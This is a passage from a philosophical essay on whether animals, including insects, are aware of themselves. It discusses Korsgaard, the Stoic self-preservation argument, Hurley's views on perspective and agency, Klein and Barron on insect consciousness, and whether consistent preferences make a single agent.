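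So Korsgaard's account allows for a self without the thought "I", but it does not support the idea of a self wholly without self-awareness. Kant wrote that having the idea "I" raises human beings infinitely above all other living beings on earth. Korsgaard grants that humans may be the only ones to have such thoughts, but holds that self-consciousness takes many forms and comes in degrees. Even animals that fail the mirror test may have some of it. Korsgaard counts pleasure and pain as forms of self-consciousness, because an animal that feels them is feeling how the world affects its own condition, and says that all animals are self-conscious in this sense.

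Pain may not be enough to show that an animal is aware of itself. An animal in pain is aware of its own condition, but the woman looking at the old photograph was also aware of herself, without realizing it. Korsgaard could reply that pain is different because an animal never feels anyone else's pain in this way. But Perry's hen could leave herself out of what she saw for the same reason, because the corn she sees in front is always in front of her. If an animal never has to work out whose pain it is feeling, it may not represent the pain as anyone's. Pain seems better evidence that the animal has a stake than that it is aware of itself.

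Korsgaard also treats having a self as a matter of degree, which depends on how unified the animal's point of view is, both at one time and over time. This unity doesn't require memories of particular events. A dog whose owner often beats it becomes fearful or aggressive, even if it remembers no particular beating, because the beatings have changed how things appear to it. An animal that digs a burrow gains a place to return to, and one that bonds with another may be uneasy when they are apart. The more an animal's experiences build on one another, the more sense it makes to say that it has a good or bad life, and not just a series of good and bad moments.

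An animal with little of an ongoing self may therefore lose less by dying, though Korsgaard is ambivalent about this conclusion. It does not follow that such an animal's pains are always less bad. A person at the dentist knows that the pain will soon be over, but an animal in pain may not know this.

However, unity over time is not the same as self-awareness. The dog's fear connects its past with its present, but does not seem to make the dog any more aware of itself. An animal could therefore have a good deal of the unity by which Korsgaard measures selves, but only a little of the self-awareness that she says comes with having a self.

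Korsgaard's account in *Prospects for a Naturalistic Explanation of the Good* (2018) requires that an animal can experience "herself trying to get or avoid something". Many people doubt that animals can do this, and if they cannot, the account is in trouble. In *Self-Awareness and Korsgaard's Naturalistic Explanation of the Good* (2018), Mark Rowlands argues that they can. This fits with his work on whether animals are persons, which relies on the idea that self-awareness can be implicit.

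How much needs defending depends on what "herself trying" means. It could mean that the animal experiences an effort that is in fact hers. A dog tugging at a stuck branch presumably feels the strain, and few who think dogs feel anything would deny it. It could also mean that the animal experiences herself *as* the one trying, which would be I-content. Feeling the strain does not establish that. The first reading seems to be enough for the dog to have a stake, because the branch attracts her and failing to get it frustrates her, whether or not she is aware of herself as the one who fails.

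### The Stoic argument from self-preservation

The Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome argued that an animal cannot seek to preserve itself unless it perceives itself. Diogenes Laertius (7.85) reports that Chrysippus, who led the school in the third century BC, held that the first thing belonging to every animal is its own constitution and its awareness of that constitution. The Stoics called an animal's attachment to what belongs to it *oikeiōsis*. Klein (2015), in *The Stoic Argument from Oikeiōsis*, connects the word with a Greek adjective for what belongs to someone through kinship or possession, and describes the attachment as both cognitive and motivational. On Klein's reading, self-perception enables animals to act in ways that suit both their surroundings and their constitutions.

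Hierocles, a Stoic of the second century AD, gave a detailed version of the argument, which appears with a commentary in Ramelli's *Hierocles the Stoic* (2009). His version has four main steps.

1. Animals perceive their own parts and what they can do with them. A bull fights with its horns forward, and a tortoise under attack pulls its soft parts into its shell. A toad that is fleeing along a precipice will not try to leap across if it doubts that it can reach the other side. It puffs itself up and drops to the bottom. (Hierocles also believed that hunted beavers bite off their own testicles, which they don't.)
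2. They perceive themselves continuously, even in sleep. On a winter night, people who are fast asleep pull the covers over whatever part of them is cold.
3. They perceive themselves from birth, because perceiving anything else involves perceiving oneself. When we perceive something hot, we also perceive ourselves being heated, and when we perceive something white, we perceive ourselves being "whitened".
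4. A newborn animal must be pleased with the way it appears to itself, displeased with it, or indifferent. If it were displeased or indifferent, it would perish, and nature's work in forming it would have been for nothing. So it is pleased, and becomes attached to itself.

Hierocles thought that a living thing could maintain itself without perceiving itself. In his view, plants have a "nature" that preserves and feeds them, but only animals have perception and impulse. So the argument applies only to creatures that preserve themselves by perceiving and acting.

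The first step shows that what those creatures do depends on information about their own bodies. Whether the toad should leap depends on how far it can jump as well as on how wide the gap is. But the toad might just see some gaps as jumpable and others as too wide. Its ability to jump would then affect how a gap looks to it, without the toad perceiving that ability or itself.

The example of sleep suggests that Hierocles meant something quite undemanding by self-perception. If someone can perceive themselves in this way while asleep, it seems more natural to call it sensitivity to one's own state than self-awareness.

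The third step is plausible for heat, because a hand that touches something hot does feel hot, but it is much less plausible for whiteness. Hierocles also argues that every governing power begins with itself. What holds a thing together must first hold itself together, so perception must first perceive itself. But an eye can see a tree without seeing itself, and it is not clear why perception as a whole should be different.

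The fourth step leaves out the possibility that a newborn has no attitude to itself at all, because it does not represent itself. If it likes milk and warmth and dislikes cold and blows, it will tend to do what keeps it alive. Its wants would then be self-interested in function, because they help preserve it, but not in content, because self-preservation is not one of the things it wants.

Seneca gives a better example in Letter 121. He says that a tortoise on its back feels no pain but keeps struggling until it is on its feet again, because it wants to be in its natural position. Liking pleasure and disliking pain would not explain this. The tortoise seems to register that its whole body is the wrong way up. Seneca also considers the objection that animals would have to be born logicians to understand something as complicated as their constitution. He replies that an infant does not know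 what a constitution is, but knows its own. So the Stoics were not claiming that animals have concepts of themselves.

The tortoise may well have bodily self-awareness, but its struggles do not prove it. To right itself, it has to detect a difference between its body's current position and the position it should be in. It does not have to represent whose body it is, any more than the simple robot did when the sensors in its joints reported on its arm. *Elementos de Etica Extractos de Estobeo y Glosas de la Suda* (2022), a Spanish edition of Hierocles, describes Stoic self-perception as bodily and practical, comparing it to what some philosophers now call the "bodily self" and contrasting it with the rational self-reflection that interested the Neoplatonists and modern philosophers. Even a bodily self may be more than the argument proves. The argument makes a good case that animals which preserve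 themselves by acting are sensitive to the condition and abilities of their own bodies, but it does not show that they are aware of those bodies as their own.

### Caring about oneself as "me"

People do care about themselves as themselves. In *Self Matters*, Guillot and O'Brien (2023) give the example of a trial in which one of ten participants received a new diabetes drug and the rest received a placebo. Halfway through, the scientists discover that the drug is very likely to cause paralysis. A participant who hears this will feel sorry for whoever took the drug. If she then learns that she took it, she will feel dread, which is a different kind of feeling.

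The philosopher Kieran Setiya doubts that "it is me" is a reason for special concern. Each of us knows what one person believes and how her limbs are placed without having to infer it, but he doesn't see why that should make us care more about her. Guillot and O'Brien answer that we also *act* as that person. When someone acts, what she changes directly is herself, and she could not be indifferent to herself without being indifferent to her own actions.

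Setiya considers this too, and replies that it would make her valuable to herself only as a means to her ends. Guillot and O'Brien disagree. To value something as a tool is to think of it as an object that is useful for doing something. A woman with a paralysed hand could use it as a tool by moving it with her other hand to press the keys of a keyboard, but people don't normally type this way. When an agent considers an action, she asks whether to do it, not whether to do it *with herself*. She is the one who sets the ends and for whom tools are useful. Guillot and O'Brien conclude that in valuing anything, she is committed to valuing herself as the one who values it.

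They are not defending selfishness or claiming that a person's own well-being matters more than anyone else's. Self-concern also doesn't depend on self-love, in their view, because a deeply depressed person who felt no self-love would still be affected in a special way by learning that she was the one who had taken the drug.

Guillot and O'Brien claim that self-concern is a presupposition of "a self-conscious creature" having any other concern. Their argument doesn't support extending this claim to everything that values anything, because it relies on what an agent would appreciate if she understood her own part in setting her ends. They accept that she can act rationally without attending to any reasons for being concerned with herself. The argument therefore doesn't show that a creature must care about itself as "me" for anything to matter to it.

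Part of the argument may also apply to animals that are not self-conscious. An agent who is deciding whether to act, rather than who should act, does not have to think of herself as an object. A tiger deciding whether to spring or wait might not think of itself as an object either, and catching the deer could still matter to it. But it could not feel the trial participant's dread, which depends on learning that "the unlucky person is me."

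## How moving animals tell their own effects from the world's

When a tiger springs at a deer, its own leap changes what it sees. Everything ahead grows larger and spreads outwards, including rocks that are not moving. If the deer bolts at the same moment, the tiger sees the effects of both movements together and has to separate them to land in the right place.

This task seems to require self-representation, because the tiger has to tell what it did from what the deer did. The forager faced a simpler version. It updated the food's position using the angle it had turned and the distance it had walked, so it needed some way to get those two numbers.

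### Subtracting one's own movement

The biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt described the problem in 1950. In the usual solution, the brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it, known as an efference copy, to the systems that process sensation. These systems use the copy to predict how the movement will change what the animal senses, then subtract the predicted change from the actual one. Whatever remains must have some other cause.

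Suppose an animal turns its head 20 degrees to the right. An object that stays still should shift 20 degrees to the left in its view. If the object shifts only 15 degrees to the left, it must have moved 5 degrees to the right. Counting shifts to the right as positive:

object's movement = actual shift − predicted shift = −15 − (−20) = 5 degrees

The method goes wrong when the command and the movement come apart, as in the last two rows of this table.

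| What happens | Predicted shift | Actual shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal turns its head 20° right; the object stays still | 20° left | 20° left | none |
| The animal turns its head 20° right; the object moves 5° right | 20° left | 15° left | 5° right |
| Somebody else turns the animal's head 20° right; the object stays still | none | 20° left | 20° left |
| The animal tries to turn its head 20° right but cannot; the object stays still | 20° left | none | 20° right |

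In the third row there is no command and so no prediction. The object will seem to swing to the left unless another sense, such as balance, registers the turn. In the last row the object will seem to jump to the right. Similarly, when people with paralysed eye muscles try to move their eyes, the world reportedly seems to jump sideways.

People can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a change in the world to their own motion. Schwenkler (2009), in *Space and Self-Awareness*, discusses a passenger in a stationary train who feels that she is moving when the train alongside pulls out.

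Small animals make these corrections too. In *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025), the philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron describe how insects use a copy of the command for a turn to cancel the turn's effects on what they see. Wind easily blows insects about, so they have to tell the effects of a gust from those of their own steering. A bacterium that follows a chemical towards its source may need little such correction, but an eye that forms images would be useless without it.

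Nothing in the subtraction represents the animal. The command specifies a turn of 20 degrees to the right, and the prediction specifies a shift of 20 degrees to the left. Neither has to specify whose head is turning, because the animal receives copies of only its own commands. But Susan Hurley held that an animal that consciously keeps track of such turns and shifts is self-conscious.

### Hurley on perspective and agency

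In Hurley's view, having a unified perspective involves keeping track of how perception and action depend on each other. The tiger's movements change what it sees, which in turn affects what it tries to do.

Hurley argued that the unity of a perspective depends on something the perceiver can do. In *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, Ward sets out one of Hurley's reasons, which she called the "just more content" argument. Suppose someone has one perception of an object as a pencil and another of it as red. Adding a third state, with the content that the first two belong together, doesn't explain what makes them part of one perspective, because we would then have to explain what unites all three. Hurley had in mind ordinary bodily actions, such as turning one's head, because many conscious animals may be incapable of intellectual acts such as judging.

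This argument is a problem for the view that a self-representation ties a point of view together. If the tiger thought "I am the one who smells the deer and feels the wind", that thought would be one more state to unify. It is less clear that the argument supports Hurley's own answer, because even if another representation cannot unify a perspective, it does not follow that action can.

Hurley also drew on cases in which the relation between sensing and moving changes. One was that of Ian Waterman, who could no longer sense where his limbs were without looking. Hurley argued that Waterman's movements became intentional actions again once vision took over the role of the lost sense. But as Ward points out, such cases show at most that perceiving and acting affect each other, not that each needs the other to exist.

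Hurley thought this kind of perspective had to meet two conditions to count as even a primitive form of self-consciousness. It had to include information about the animal itself, and that information had to belong to the animal, not just to some part of its nervous system. Keeping track of one's own movements clearly meets the first condition. Comparing the tiger with a reflex shows how it could meet the second. A reflex produces the same response to the same signal every time, but a tiger that has drifted to the left may correct its course if it is still after the deer, or carry on if the deer has gone left too. The tiger's response depends on what it perceives and intends, which must be at least roughly consistent for the response to make sense, so Hurley attributes the information to the tiger.

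An unconscious system might meet both conditions. Hurley therefore speaks of perspectival self-consciousness only when conscious perceptions or intentions are involved.

None of this requires a concept of oneself. By Evans's test, a creature has such a concept only if it can think of itself as having any property it can conceive of. An animal could fail this test and still use information about its own movements to steer towards prey. It might be unable to use that information to think about how another animal moves, or about what it itself did yesterday.

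Hurley defined self-consciousness so broadly because she wanted to say that consciousness requires it without denying that babies and animals are conscious. She acknowledged that one could also avoid this denial by reserving self-consciousness for creatures with concepts and saying that consciousness does not require it. The choice is partly about words, but there is also a real question about whether a tiger that keeps track of its movements is aware of itself *as* itself. Hurley's first condition requires only information about oneself, which the woman looking at the old photograph also had.

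Hurley would say that the tiger has more than the woman did, because keeping track of what one does involves being aware of one's own agency. This seems right for the visitor who walks round a statue and takes the view to be changing because she is walking. But usually the correction works so well that there is nothing to notice, as when people turn their heads and the room just looks still.

### A common frame for targets, actions and needs

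The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker took this stillness as a clue to what consciousness does. In *The liabilities of mobility*, Merker (2005) points out that people are aware of a stable world in which they can act, but not of the many adjustments their brains make to extract that world from the signals of sense organs that turn on a moving body. Hurley could accept this, because she distinguishes processes in the brain from the perceptions and intentions they make possible. Still, if the adjustments stay out of awareness, an animal might be conscious of the deer and the ground without being aware of itself as the cause of anything.

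In *Insects join the consciousness fray*, Merker (2016) gives a reason why a moving animal's view of the world should have one centre. Such an animal has to choose a target and a movement and decide which of its needs comes first, and these choices depend on one another. A thirsty tiger may do better to walk to a nearby pool than to stalk a distant deer. But if there is a ravine in front of the pool, or if the tiger has not eaten for days, the deer may be the better choice.

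Merker argues that an animal saves energy by making these choices together, in a common frame. He describes a decision-making centre inside a map of the body, which is inside a map of the world. All three use the same coordinates, measured from the animal. He suggests that this arrangement produces the ordinary experience of facing a world from inside a body.

The centre of such a frame could be just a point to measure from, like the "here" on Schellenberg's map. The body map is more than that, because it stands for the animal's own body. Merker allows that an animal might do without a body map in some circumstances.

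### The case for insects

Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, argued that insect brains build a frame of this sort, and that insects therefore have the capacity for subjective experience. By this they meant simply being aware of the world. It does not require awareness of oneself as a subject. Birch (2022), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, describes their reasoning as an argument from analogy that depends on Merker's theory. It has three steps:

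1. In vertebrates, the midbrain models the moving animal in its surroundings, and this is enough for consciousness even without a cortex, the brain's outer layer.
2. Structures in the insect brain do the same job.
3. So these structures are enough for consciousness in insects.

The evidence for the first step comes mostly from people. Klein and Barron (2016) summarise it in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*. They note that damage to the cortex can remove whole categories of experience, such as parts of vision, but they find no part of the cortex on which the capacity to experience anything at all reliably depends. Damage to the midbrain can impair that capacity, and many general anaesthetics act mainly on structures below the cortex.

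For the second step, Klein and Barron compare what the parts of each brain do:

| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving animal among the things around it | superior colliculus | central complex |
| Registering needs such as hunger | hypothalamus and nearby structures | small clusters of neurons |
| Learning what things are worth | parts of the midbrain and basal ganglia | mushroom bodies |
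| Settling the competition between actions | basal ganglia | protocerebrum |

The central complex gets information about polarised light, moving objects and the insect's own posture and movement. Fruit flies can use the central complex to hold a course by sight or by sensing their own movements. According to the 2025 paper, an insect can keep a record of its heading for a while after losing sight of whatever it was steering by. The mushroom bodies add information about value. Cues associated with food attract an insect only when it is hungry, and what it has learned about an object affects whether the central complex turns the insect towards the object or away.

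Some animals lack such a system. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses and hunt actively, but they have no central control. Each sense organ acts on the muscles near it, and the combined effect steers the jellyfish. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has a central nervous system, which combines several senses and can learn, but it cannot sense where things are. When hungry, it moves about more, in random directions, whereas a hungry ant or bee returns to where it found food before. Klein and Barron conclude that the worm responds only to its immediate state and surroundings, and doubt that it experiences anything.

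A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, compared with 68 million in a mouse. Klein and Barron think this small number matters only if it prevents the brain from being organised in the right way, and Merker agrees. He notes that about 164,000 pixels would be enough to represent everything a person sees in black and white through one eye, because human vision is sharp only near the centre.

### Objections and replies

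Most critics dispute the first step. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) argues that human experience needs the cortex and rejects Merker's evidence to the contrary. Part of that evidence was the behaviour of rats without a cortex, which may show that the rest of the brain can organise movement but does not settle whether the rats felt anything.

Allen-Hermanson (2016), in *Is cortex unnecessary?*, also thinks that Klein and Barron overestimated their evidence. One of the studies they cited, on people waking from anaesthesia, reported that minimal cortical activity is necessary for consciousness. In *Insect consciousness* (2016), Klein and Barron reply to their critics that the study's wording was "only minimal" activity, and that consciousness returned before the cortex had fully recovered. This correction is fair, but it still means that some cortical activity is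 necessary.

Another objection concerns blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet can guess accurately what is there. If the midbrain were enough for experience, one might expect them to see it. Klein and Barron reply that their claim is about the capacity to have any experience, not about particular contents. People with blindsight still have that capacity, since they can hear, feel pain and see in the rest of the visual field.

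Klein and Barron also discuss a suggestion by the biologist Jon Mallatt and the neurologist Todd Feinberg that the cortex took over functions that older structures once performed. If so, people might need a cortex for experience even though animals that never had one do not. This would protect the argument from some of the evidence about human patients, but it would also weaken the first step, because evidence that the human midbrain supports consciousness would be harder to find.

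In response to Key (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?*, Klein and Barron consider Key's stricter requirement that a conscious nervous system have "observer" networks that monitor its own sensory processing. They object that this comes close to putting a second brain inside the first. They add that if observing just means summarising sensory signals and feeding the results back, insect brains already do it.

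Merker's own doubts are about the second step. In 2007 he wrote that insects lack the central mechanisms his theory requires. By 2016 he thought Klein and Barron had found plausible candidates, but he wanted studies of whether the different kinds of information are combined in one set of coordinates. This bears on whether an insect has a single point of view. If one system tracks the location of flowers, another tracks hunger, and each influences the wings separately, the insect might forage quite well without a common frame.

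The 2025 paper partly meets this concern by loosening the requirement. Klein and Barron now think the frame can take any form that lets the animal compare its possible next actions, and need not be a simple map of the animal in the world. A foraging bee, for example, needs nectar and pollen, but must also save energy for the flight home and avoid predators. For each available action, her brain estimates a separate value for each kind of gain or loss. How much each one matters depends on how hungry she is and what the colony needs, so a fixed trade-off between nectar and safety would serve her badly.

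On this account, *C. elegans* falls short for a slightly different reason than before. Its drives run in parallel and inhibit one another instead of feeding into a common way of comparing actions. Looking for this common comparison seems a better test of whether an animal has a single point of view, because it covers how the animal combines its needs and perceptions, not just whether it can locate things. It is also harder to apply, because Klein and Barron have not identified the exact computation that makes the comparison possible, and they think solving the same problem another way might not be enough for consciousness.

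In *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, published in the same month, Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) review the wider evidence, including research on how insects predict events and distinguish themselves from others. They conclude that there can still be no formal certainty about whether insects are conscious. Someone could also accept Klein and Barron's account of how a bee's brain models the bee in its surroundings and still ask why this should be called consciousness. But if they are right about the modelling, the bee has an organised point of view, whether or not it feels anything.

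### Predicting effects and representing oneself

Klein and Barron have given different answers on whether an animal that predicts its own effects represents itself or only the effects. In 2016 they wrote that this kind of modelling lets an organism represent "itself and its place" in the world. In 2025 they described the animal's perspective as "lightweight and tacit" and said it does not represent the animal as itself. They instead adopted Schellenberg's notion of here-content, in which an insect represents the world from here.

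The later answer fits the head-turn example better. The calculation takes in the animal's own movement but subtracts it, and the result is about the object. Schwenkler borrows a similar example from the philosopher Alva Noë. When an aircraft takes off, the front of the cabin looks to passengers as if it is rising, although they tilt with the plane and the pattern of light reaching their eyes stays the same. Their inner ears have detected the tilt, and this information about the passengers themselves affects their experience by changing how the cabin looks.

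The passenger in the stationary train is a harder case, because she feels that *she* is moving. Perhaps some animals have experiences like hers. But an animal could register that "here" is moving past the things around it, and brace itself, without representing anyone as moving.

Wotton (2024) argues in *The Philosopher and the Beetle* that predictive processing, a popular theory of the brain, leads to a much stronger conclusion. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain either corrects its model of the world or moves the body to make the prediction come true. Not every error is worth responding to. A movement in the bushes could be a predator or just the wind, so the brain gives more weight to error signals it expects to be reliable. In the standard version of the theory, attention is this weighting.

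Wotton argues that any creature which works in this way and can attend to things can explicitly represent itself as an agent. His reasoning goes like this:

1. The creature does things that normally affect only itself, such as eating and scratching. It guides them with information that is normally about itself, such as where its limbs are. That is enough for what Perry calls a "self-notion", so the creature has a model of itself.
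2. This model can be wrong, just as someone can feel that her face is flushed when she is not blushing. So the creature will sometimes receive error signals about itself.
3. A creature that can attend gives more weight to reliable error signals, including those about itself. So it can attend to itself.
4. A creature explicitly represents whatever it attends to. So it can explicitly represent itself.

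If this is right, beetles explicitly represent themselves. Most people would find that surprising. Daniel Dennett, for example, wrote that a hermit crab's organisation implies that it has a shell, but that the crab does not represent itself as having one. Wotton lists four ways to respond:

- keep the intuition that such animals do not represent themselves, and reject the theory of attention
- keep the theory of attention, and accept that they do
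- keep both the intuition and the theory of attention, and reject Perry's account of self-knowledge
- keep all three, but deny that predictive processing applies to every organism that maintains itself

Someone could accept the conclusion without believing that beetles think "I am a beetle", since Wotton claims only that beetles have one building block of such thoughts. But he leans towards the last option, and suggests that perhaps only some brains predict. This preserves the intuition about beetles only if their brains are not among those that do. Evidence that insects predict the effects of their own turns makes that harder to claim, although an animal can make some predictions without its whole brain working in the way the theory describes.

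The argument itself also has a problem. Suppose a beetle's leg is 5 degrees further forward than its brain predicted, and the beetle attends to the error. It then explicitly represents where the leg is, but it may not explicitly represent whose leg it is. Wotton follows Dennett in counting information as implicit when the system does not store it but it follows from something the system does store. The leg's owner could be implicit in roughly this way, because signals from the beetle's joints only ever come from the beetle. Attending to the signal would then make the leg's position explicit but not its owner.

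Wotton could reply that the signal is a self-representation because it belongs to the beetle's self-notion, and his definition of self-representation includes anything that does. But a store of information can do both jobs that define a self-notion without containing anything that stands for its owner. The forager's stored distance and angle, for example, change as it moves and guide it to food that only it will eat. This response is a mild form of the third option, since it keeps Perry's description of what the information does and denies only that information with this role must represent the creature it is about. Perry's example of a hen who pecks at the corn in front of her without any idea of herself suggests that Perry could accept this.

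A body map is a better candidate for self-representation than a copy of a motor command. When a beetle cleans its antennae, it has to direct its legs to a part of its own body. If it uses a map of its body to do this, the map would count as a self-representation by Anderson and Perlis's test, because the beetle acts on itself whenever it acts on what the map represents. The beetle still might not be self-aware, because the map might guide its legs without the beetle being conscious of anything.

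## Whether consistent goals make one agent

A beetle might clean its antennae using a body map, search for food when hungry and run from shadows, without anything connecting these activities. It would then be unclear whether the beetle was one agent or several. A tiger seems to be one agent because its aims and perceptions work together. It circles because it wants the deer and notices that the wind has changed. If one tiger wanted the deer and another noticed the wind, neither would have this reason to circle.

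This suggests a simple account of a subject, meaning the one who has certain aims and perceptions. A subject exists wherever aims and perceptions fit together well enough to explain what happens as one agent's action. People who explain an action by a want and a perception already assume that both belong to the same agent. On this account, belonging to the same agent simply means fitting together in this way. A tiger or a person could then be a subject without self-awareness.

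### What acting for a reason requires

Hurley worked out what such explanations require, although she did not think coherence was enough to make one agent. In *Making sense of animals*, she argues that an animal without general concepts can still act for its own reasons. Its actions must depend on its aims and perceptions taken together, which she calls holism, and it must be able to make mistakes.

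Experiments on rats show what holism adds to a trained response. A rat learns to approach the place where food arrives, and it keeps approaching even if the experimenter changes the set-up so that approaching stops the food from coming. So it is not approaching *in order to* get food. By contrast, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less when pressing no longer brings food. The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson conclude that lever pressing is an intentional action, because it depends both on wanting the food and on information about how to get it, so the same want would lead to a different action if the information changed.

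A thermostat has a simple kind of holism, since it heats or stops heating depending on both its target and the temperature of the room. But if a thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps the room at 23, nothing in its own workings determines whether it is failing to reach 20 or succeeding at reaching 23, though the people who installed it can say which. Hurley thinks that whether an animal has failed or succeeded depends partly on how complex and flexible its control of its behaviour is, and partly on what that behaviour evolved to do. Korsgaard's fish makes a mistake when it bites at tinsel because its biting evolved to catch food.

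Hurley admits that this argument is not conclusive, but points out that concepts would not remove the difficulty. Suppose that someone can work out that if Ann outranks Bob and Bob outranks Carl, then Ann outranks Carl, but cannot reason in the same way about which tree has the most fruit. Her having concepts does not settle whether she is making a mistake about trees or correctly following a strange rule that applies only to rank.

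Neither requirement involves self-awareness. Hurley also allows that an agent's reasons can be unconscious, so meeting both requirements would not show that an animal feels anything.

### A rat that pays to go in circles

Preferences provide a clear example of a mistake that an animal could make without concepts. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, includes this norm:

If an agent prefers a to b and b to c at a given time, it should not prefer c to a at that time.

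Hurley's example of an agent that violates the norm is a rat that prefers sex to food, food to avoiding pain, and avoiding pain to sex. Its choices could reveal these preferences even if it had no concept of sex, food or pain.

A thought experiment about a rat in three connected rooms shows what is wrong with such preferences. One room contains a mate and another contains food, but the floors of both give mild shocks. The third is empty and has a safe floor. The experimenter makes one door available at a time, and the rat must press a lever ten times to open it. Each new door becomes available before the rat has had time to eat or mate.

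| The rat is with | It can move to | Why it moves | Presses so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| the food | the mate | it prefers sex to food | 10 |
| the mate | the safe room | it prefers avoiding pain to sex | 20 |
| the safe room | the food | it prefers food to avoiding pain | 30 |

The rat is now back where it started, thirty presses worse off. If its preferences stay the same and it considers each door separately, it will go around again, and after 100 laps it will have pressed the lever 3,000 times for nothing. No scale of value could match its choices. If V(x) is the value of x to the rat, then V(sex) > V(food) > V(avoiding pain) > V(sex), which would make sex worth more than itself.

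A rat that eats until it is full and then looks for a mate is not inconsistent, because consistency is required only among preferences held at the same time. A rat that could foresee its choices leading it back to where it started might refuse to move, but its preferences would still form a cycle.

Someone could defend the circling rat by denying that it has only three options. Perhaps food when it could have had a mate is one option, and food when it could have been safe is another. The rat then has these preferences:

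- sex instead of food, over food instead of sex
- food instead of safety, over safety instead of food
- safety instead of sex, over sex instead of safety

No option appears twice, so the cycle has gone. The same trick would make any series of choices consistent.

Hurley concludes that a norm of consistency means something only if there are limits on what can count as a preference. Sometimes it is right to count the same option as two different ones, depending on the alternatives. A guest may prefer a large slice of cake to a small one, but take the small one when only one large slice is left, because taking it would be rude. Politeness gives a rat no such reason, and food nourishes it equally well whatever was in the next room. So to judge whether an animal's aims are consistent, we already need some idea of what could matter to it.

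### Why consistency does not count agents

Suppose two ants from the same nest both want a dead moth to be in the nest, and both perceive that it is lying on the path. Their aims and perceptions are consistent, and even identical, but they are still two ants.

Animals' aims may not show us how many animals there are, even if each animal seems to want food in its own mouth. As with the forager, the want might just be for "food in the mouth". We can tell two such wants apart by whose mouth would have to be full, but only if we already know that there are two animals.

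Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, gives the problem a more exact form. A lecturer who sees a listener's face and hears her own voice has these experiences together. Her seeing his face and his hearing her voice, on the other hand, are separate. Hurley uses the letter i for whatever makes the difference:

Whenever a thought that p and a simultaneous thought that q have the same i, a thought that both p and q are true also has that i.

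If p and q contradict each other so plainly that nobody could think both at once, they cannot share an i. Researchers have used this kind of reasoning to argue that some split-brain patients have two minds. But if p and q are consistent, that doesn't show whether they share an i, because separate people can have consistent thoughts, or even the same thought.

Consistency doesn't seem to be necessary for being one agent either. A woman looking for a flat might prefer the first to the second because it is closer to work, the second to the third because it is cheaper, and the third to the first because it has a garden. Nobody would conclude that she is more than one agent. She has made a mistake only because all three preferences are hers. If three friends had one preference each, none of them would have made a mistake. So we have to know whose preferences they are before we can call their inconsistency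 a mistake, and we cannot use consistency to find that out.

One animal's aims can fit together rather badly, which is a difficulty for the account even if, as a defender could point out, it requires aims to fit together only "well enough". When experimenters make rats associate sugar with nausea, the rats immediately become less inclined to approach the place where sugar arrives, but what they have learned doesn't stop them pressing a lever for sugar until they have tasted it again.

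A chimpanzee called Sheba was even more inconsistent. In an experiment by Sarah Boysen, Sheba pointed at one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimp got the sweets in that dish, and Sheba got the others. She kept pointing at the fuller dish. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals that Sheba had learned, she immediately began choosing the smaller number and so got more sweets. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba pointed at the larger amount again.

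Hurley describes such an animal as having "islands of practical rationality". An alternative explanation is that Sheba always knew what to do but could not stop herself from pointing at the dish with more food. But in a later experiment, three out of five chimps also chose well when one dish held sweets and the other a numeral, although the sweets should have been especially tempting. On either explanation, Sheba was one chimp throughout, and it is hard to say how much more inconsistent her choices would have to be before we should count her as two agents.

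### Why thinking "I" does not make one subject

A creature's thinking of all its thoughts and aims as its own would not explain why they belong together, so it gives no reason to think that being a single subject requires self-awareness. As with the perceptions of the red pencil, such a thought would be one more state to unite with the rest. Hurley developed this "just more content" argument further in *Consciousness in Action* (1998), but an earlier version shows more exactly why the word "I" does not help.

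Hurley builds on Bernard Williams's discussion of Descartes, who reasoned "I think, therefore I am." Georg Lichtenberg objected that Descartes was entitled to claim only that "there is thinking going on". Williams replied that if we know only that there is a thought that it is raining and a thought that the shop is shut, we can't tell whether anybody thinks that it is raining *and* the shop is shut.

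It is tempting to fill the gap by adding "I" to what the thoughts are about:

- There is a thought: "I am thinking that it is raining."
- There is a thought: "I am thinking that the shop is shut."

But both could be true because Ann has one thought and Bob has the other. Adding a name to the thoughts would not ensure that one person has both, since two women could both be called Susan Hurley, and each could believe that she was the only one. The thoughts are united by the same person having them, and their content does not determine whether that is so.

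Hurley thinks we can't settle whether thoughts belong to one mind just by looking for a thought that combines them. If there is a thought that it is raining and the shop is shut, both parts belong to one mind, but the same problem then arises for the combined thoughts. Suppose there is a thought that p and q, and also a thought that q and r. Either one thought that q belongs to both, or there are two copies of it, perhaps in two minds. The thoughts have the same content in either case, so we can't use their content to decide between the two.

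The philosopher Michael Lockwood (1994), in *Issues of Unity and Objectivity*, found Hurley's principle too strong because anyone who thought that p and that q would also have to think that p and q, then that q and (p and q), and so on forever. Hurley accepted that a weaker principle might be enough. Lockwood had no major objection to her conclusion that something besides the contents of thoughts must unite them.

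According to *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, Hurley suggested in 1998 that states belong to one perspective if they are coherent and depend on a single causal loop between sensing and moving. The coherent ants would then have two perspectives, because each has its own loop. The loops overlap somewhat, since each ant feels the other's tugs when both pull at the moth. But an ant's own movements affect what it senses far more constantly than its nest-mate's do, so we may still be able to count two loops without knowing exactly where each one ends.

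Lockwood would instead look for the basis of unity inside the brain. Hurley had imagined someone born without the main connection between the two halves of the brain, whose halves had always exchanged information through outside signals. She asked why this exchange should unite a mind any less than nerve fibres do. Lockwood replied that if it could unite a mind, conjoined twins whose heads were close together could come to share at least part of one consciousness. He found this absurd, but recognised that others might accept it. His objection concerns consciousness, which may not have the same boundaries as agency. For example, twins who coordinated everything they did might act as one agent without feeling each other's pains.

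### Rovane on commitment to unity

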